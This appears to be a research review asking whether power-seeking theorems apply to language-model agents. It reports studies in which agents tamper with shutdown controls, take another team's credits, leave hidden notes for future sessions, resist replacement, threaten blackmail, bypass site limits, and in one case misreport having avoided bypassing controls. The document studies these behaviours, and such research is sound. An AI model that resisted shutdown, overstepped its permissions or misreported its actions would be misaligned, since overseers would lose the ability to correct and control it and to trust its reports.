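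None of this establishes that language models choose among outcomes in the way the theorems require. Preparing for "rabbit" affects a few words. To meet the theorems' conditions, the coding agent would have to keep its write access now because of something it could do with that access much later, and behave differently if that later use were no longer possible.

The table applies the conditions to language-model agents in general.

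| Condition | Does it hold? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions leave more options open | Usually, if the agent's actions affect its permissions, budget or running time | Fixed sessions and permissions that the agent can't affect |
| The agent sees the full state, and the options are exactly symmetric | Rarely outside small simulations | A simpler environment, or theorems that allow hidden information and approximate symmetry |
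| Changing the goal redirects the whole run | Often, through the prompt, but less so where the model refuses or lacks the skill | Better instruction-following and greater ability |
| Permuted goals are still allowed goals | For interchangeable tasks, such as a choice of machine, but not for real tasks in general | A narrower set of tasks, or a count weighted by what people actually ask for |
| Only the values of outcomes affect the choice | No, because imitation makes some outcomes likelier from the start | Stronger optimisation, or an unfamiliar situation in which the bias is weaker |
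| The agent doesn't stop regardless of its goal | Only partly, if training has taught it to accept shutdown | Prompts that weaken deference, or situations the training didn't cover |
| Later consequences affect present choices | To some extent, with mixed evidence inside models and clearer foresight when the agent writes plans or simulates results | Larger models, training on their own output, or software that searches ahead |

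## What experiments with language-model agents have found

If the theorems extend to language-model agents, experiments should show three patterns. Agents should keep their options open across many unrelated tasks. They should do so more often when the options help with the current task. Training that rewards outcomes should strengthen this tendency, at least where keeping options open helped earn the reward.

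One agent resisting shutdown in one experiment isn't enough, because other things could explain it. The agent may be choosing by where the run will end, as the theorems require. But it may only have a habit of finishing tasks, and treat a request to stop as one more obstacle. It may be imitating the many stories in which an AI fights for its survival. Or it may have misread its instructions, for example by taking a genuine request for a trick. These explanations make different predictions about how option-keeping will respond to changes in an experiment:

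| Explanation | The option stops helping with the task | The option helps only much later | The instructions become clearer | The scene looks less like an AI story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by outcomes | Less | Little change if the agent is far-sighted | Less, if the agent also values obeying | No change |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Less | Less | Perhaps less | No change |
| Imitating stories | No change | No change | Perhaps less | Less |
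| Misreading instructions | Depends on the mistake | Depends on the mistake | Less | No change |

A far-sighted agent and one with a habit of finishing tasks differ mainly in how they treat options whose benefits come much later. No study so far has varied how long those benefits take to arrive.

### Shortcuts in simulated office work

The best evidence on whether usefulness matters comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven tasks in a simulated workplace, where the agent types commands and can read policy documents, logs and notes. Each task has an official route and a shortcut. In one, the agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. In another, it must submit analyses before its machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to interfere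 with the shutdown controls. The other shortcuts include overriding maintenance controls, using an account with more privileges and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. A program inspected the simulated machine after each run, so the results don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Every model did every task three times in each of eight variants, which makes 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The totals and differences that the paper reports give these counts for the variants:

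| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

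The two variants that permit the shortcut are the most informative pair because they differ only in whether the shortcut is useful. Comparing them is like sealing off the rooms beyond the robot's hub to see whether the robot still drives in. An agent with a fixed preference for extra resources, whether learned from stories or from habit, should have taken them in both variants. The count drops from 17 to 1 when the shortcut is useless, as the second prediction requires. But a habit of finishing tasks would also produce this drop, because a useless shortcut doesn't help finish the task.

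Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points. Even then, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, although it was the only way to succeed. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 scaled back the services as far as it safely could, was still 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall but reported it and left the task unfinished. An agent that cared only about the outcome of the task would have taken the credits. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the size of the increase is specific to how their seven tasks work.

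Raising the stakes made no difference, but this is only weak evidence that agents don't choose by outcomes. The official route was open in that variant, and agents completed 98.9% of tasks whenever it was open, so even an agent that strongly preferred to finish had little reason to take the shortcut. Combining critical stakes with a blocked official route would have tested whether agents choose by outcomes, but none of the eight variants did so.

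The results fit the first prediction less well than the second. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and together account for 66.3% of the cases. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, but each had only 168 runs, so a true rate of about 1% could easily have gone undetected. Three tasks (the budget, the maintenance controls and the machine about to close) account for 84.9% of the cases. The remaining four tasks produced 13 cases in 960 runs. One of those four, the task with hidden notes for future sessions, is the closest the study comes to testing an option whose benefit comes later.

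Misread instructions can explain some of the cases but probably not most. A vague policy raised the count from 4 to 14. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and judged 83 to be real shortcuts towards the task. In 69 of those, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document marking the boundary, before acting, though opening a document doesn't guarantee understanding it. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the shortcuts in blocked tasks from 13 out of 18 to 4 out of 18, so the agents evidently didn't always give enough weight to what they had read.

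The records also show little sign of long-range planning. In 74 of the 83 cases, the agent tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut later, typically after the official route had stalled. By then the shortcut would remove the immediate obstacle, so an agent needed hardly any foresight to use it. However, a far-sighted agent that preferred to obey the rules would also have tried the official route first, so the order of events doesn't settle whether the agents planned ahead. If the agents were acting out a story about their own survival, the existential framing should have led to more cases, but there were 3 with it and 4 without it.

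### Requests to stop

Shutdown is the theorems' most common example, and experiments on it have been the most affected by ambiguous instructions. According to *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that follow-up analysis of shutdown resistance in a simple maths setting attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions and prompt wording.

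Biyani and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity. They cut off recordings of agents at various points, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The request had six versions, ranging from a plain "stop now" to a notice that production was down and the company needed the resources. The model could check a digital signature to verify whether the request came from its trusted operator.

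Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of not complying was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The rates had been much higher in earlier runs without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that an agent would read during a task, where the right response is to carry on working. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

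| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

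The most striking case is Fable 5, which ignored 23% of genuine requests to stop, and nearly all fake ones, when it had no way to check who was asking. It complied with every genuine request once it was given a check. Being able to verify a request would not remove a preference for staying on, so Fable 5 seems to have ignored the earlier requests because it could not confirm their source. The check was not the only change, however, since the new instructions also named a trusted operator and reminded the agent that it could verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns but stopped for most of the fake requests, so a low rate of resistance can mean that an agent will stop for anyone.

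On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the responses that didn't comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. These were still under 1% of all responses, and the figure is lower for the two benchmarks. Not all of these responses were resistance. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat cases with a recorded reason, the agent agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but then chose the action that meant "postpone". Kimi took a warning about its token budget as a reason to finish the fix faster.

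The most common reason agents gave on SWE-chat, at 25.8%, was that the task came first. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but a comparison between the six requests also suggests that agents resisted in order to finish the task. In all three datasets, they resisted least when the request was a notice that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes, even though it didn't explicitly order them to stop. Such a notice would remove the reason to continue for an agent trying to deliver the code, but not for one acting out a story about survival. The six requests also differ in tone and length, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between useful and useless shortcuts.

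The timing of resistance is harder to interpret. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, where more of the agents explained that they had nearly finished. This is consistent with a habit of finishing tasks, but also with discounting later reward, since an agent that discounts values the finished task more when it is only a few steps away. On Terminal-Bench, resistance was lower at the end than in the middle, and Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% in the first part of the recordings to 2.9% in the last, mostly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious.

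Resistance that serves only the assigned task still matters, because the theorems don't require a lasting desire to survive. An agent whose goal comes from the prompt could work out anew in each session that stopping would prevent success, and agents with very different prompts would then resist for the same reason. A developer may be able to remove that reason by stating in the prompt that stopping takes priority, but this might not work on a goal that the model acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals from the prompt. They also tested only how agents respond once a request to stop arrives, so an agent that had secretly prevented anyone from sending one would count as fully compliant.

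Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Two other models judged how much the conversations looked like evaluations, and gave the benchmark conversations scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use. The rate of resistance on SWE-chat lies between the rates on the two benchmarks, so the results show no simple pattern of models resisting more when the scene looks real.

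### Models that judge their own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing its current AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. Each model gave its recommendation twice, once playing the current system and once playing the proposed successor, with the same scores both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current system when playing that system but recommends replacing it when playing the successor.

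The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering. Four models scored between 26% and 29%, near the 25% expected from tossing a coin in each role. But tossing a coin would also lead a model to argue against its own role in a quarter of the scenarios, and Migliarini and colleagues found this extremely rare.

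So the models do favour whichever system they are playing, but this doesn't show that they do so for the reason the theorems give. They are supposed to decide which system serves the company better, and the successor has the better scores. An agent that cared about that outcome would usually accept replacement unless switching was costly, and it would estimate the cost in the same way in both roles. Resistance is useful here only to an agent with some goal of its own that the successor wouldn't share. The study changes the model's role and keeps the goal fixed, whereas the theorems vary the goal.

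Role-play is the main confound. A model told "you are the deployed system" may argue for its side as a lawyer would, particularly when its answer has no consequences. Small changes to the prompt had effects consistent with this. For Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when the prompt described the other system as a competitor, and fell to 67.9% when it described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the same model. Telling the model to put the company's utility above its personal interests lowered the rate to 48.3%.

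Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. Overall, these judgments agreed much more with the recommendations models made as the successor than with those they made as the old system, which suggests that most of the bias lies in resisting replacement. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, the result depended on how much better the successor was. When it was only slightly better, the model mostly preferred to keep the old system when judging as an outsider, and its recommendations as the successor were the ones that differed, because they favored replacement.

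More reasoning generally reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. If models resisted because they had worked out that staying in use would serve their goals, more reasoning should have increased the bias. However, reasoning models are also better at noticing tests, which may explain some of the drop. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt cut the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33.2% to 19.7%, but did not reduce it for the non-reasoning version.

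Sonnet's low score isn't clearly a sign of good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and product names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including GPT-5. GPT-5 had scored 68.6% on a hard science test, while Sonnet had scored 83.4%.

The best evidence that models imitate stories comes from a different kind of test, in which Claude threatened blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. The company says newer models no longer do it. If its diagnosis is right, results from dramatic scenes about an AI's survival may be poor evidence of how an agent behaves when it is short of cloud credits, and vice versa.

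### Before and after training on outcomes

The third prediction is about training, and only the OLMo-3 study by Alparslan and colleagues follows one model through its training stages. Looking at those stages more closely changes how to interpret the rise and fall in the model's scores.

Between learning from example answers and reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. That step raised the share of answers with the relevant kind of reasoning from 25.0% to 38.2%, nearly two thirds of the rise to the peak of 46.1%. The peak was a single reading at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and the other readings over the first 450 steps were between 34% and 41%. With 76 scenarios, the uncertainty around the peak reading runs from 34% to 58%, so there may have been no real peak. The later decline is much clearer. The share fell from 31.6%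 at step 600 to 22.4% at step 800, below the initial 25.0%.

The score of the larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. It was higher than the smaller version's score at both stages. That would matter if the pattern continued in larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish that it does.

This appears to contradict the third prediction, but the test is weak because keeping options open does little to help a model earn rewards for checkable answers. The scores also measure only what a model writes. In one scenario, the model is asked to describe its plans "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", and it may describe a scheme simply because the wording suggests one. Preference training could then raise the score by making the model more likely to give the answer a prompt suggests, without changing what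 it would do with real tools.

An agent's text can also make its behaviour look better than it was. In one of the workplace runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the controls on a training job and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. A judge who read only that final report would have recorded good behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they reach a conclusion, so some of the decline could reflect answers that were cut off before they reached a plan. The two judge models did agree most often about the final release, on 88% of its answers, compared with an average of 69% across all stages.

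A better test of the prediction would take models from the same sequence of training stages and run them on the workplace tasks, where a program checks what the agent did. Ideally it would also compare training in which extra access helps to earn the reward with training in which it doesn't. If outcome-driven choice explains the tendency, it should grow mainly in the first case. If a general habit of finishing tasks explains it, it could grow in both.

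### What happened in real use

Agents also run into restrictions outside experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups cases into four categories. In two, Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. It reached data that required a token or a fee, and it used outside services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

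These incidents look more like the budget task, in which an obstacle blocks the agent's assignment and a workaround is readily available, than like an AI fighting for survival. The agent may have chosen the workaround because of the outcome it would produce, or it may simply have a habit of finishing tasks. An incident report can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody ran the same job with the workaround made useless. Claude may also have mistaken some limits for technical faults to fix rather than rules to obey.

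Some more serious incidents may have happened partly because agents misread their situation. In a September 2026 report on those incidents, Anthropic describes re-creating one scenario as a simulation and running two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. An agent that mistakenly reached the same conclusion on the live internet could do damage even if it had no interest in keeping its options open.

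### A test that permutes goals

These studies vary the role a model plays, the rules, the usefulness of a shortcut, the wording of a request or the stage of training. The theorems instead require reassigning the same values among the same outcomes, which an experiment could do with fairly few resources.

Suppose an agent in a sandbox can deliver one of four reports: amber, blue, green or red. Ending the session at once delivers amber. To deliver any of the others, the agent must keep the session open for another twenty steps. The prompt assigns the values 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four reports and lets the agent stop at any time. The experimenter runs all 24 possible assignments and records which report the agent delivers in each run.

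An agent that always gets the best report keeps the session open under 18 of the 24 assignments. An agent with a strong bias towards stopping, which a language model can acquire through imitation, might keep it open under none. The experimenter can also check the theorem's condition directly. For each assignment under which the agent usually ends the session, the experimenter swaps amber's value with that of each other report in turn and checks whether the agent now usually keeps the session open. If it does after every swap, and no two swaps produce the same assignment, the three-to-one majority must follow.

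Twenty runs for each assignment would make 480 runs per model. If an agent has a 70% chance of staying on under some assignment, there is about a 95% chance that it will stay on in more than half of the twenty runs, which is good enough for a first look.

If the agent mostly stayed on, that wouldn't show why, so the experiment needs a second layout with the structure reversed. In this layout, ending the session lets the agent leave an order for any one of blue, green and red, which another program delivers, while staying on can lead only to amber. An agent that chooses by outcomes should end the session in 18 of the assignments. An agent that imitates stories about survival, or one that habitually keeps working, should still tend to stay on. This reversal is the most useful part of the design, because in nearly all existing tests the action that keeps options open also keeps the agent running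 or gets the task done.

Other versions of the experiment would test the remaining conditions. If green and red were unavailable, staying on should be best under only half of the assignments. Moving the three reports from one step away to two hundred would measure how far ahead the agent looks, which would distinguish foresight from a tendency to take whatever is nearest. Adding a verified request to stop, in a separate batch of runs, would measure how often the agent complies and whether that depends on its goal. Training separate models on permuted rewards would test whether training can retarget the agent, rather than whether the prompt can.

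One objection is that a prompt with points in it is a puzzle that any competent model will solve. Passing would then show that the model follows instructions and can plan twenty steps ahead, and the 18 out of 24 would come from the experimenter's layout. That fairly describes what the theorem claims, but not what worries people about real agents. A second version should therefore drop the points and use ordinary requests, such as delivering a file to one of several destinations, where people could plausibly want any of the outcomes. The agent would have to discover that it can reach one destination now and the others only if it keeps its access. The result to look for is an agent that keeps access it won't need for another hundred steps, and gives it up when someone removes that later use.
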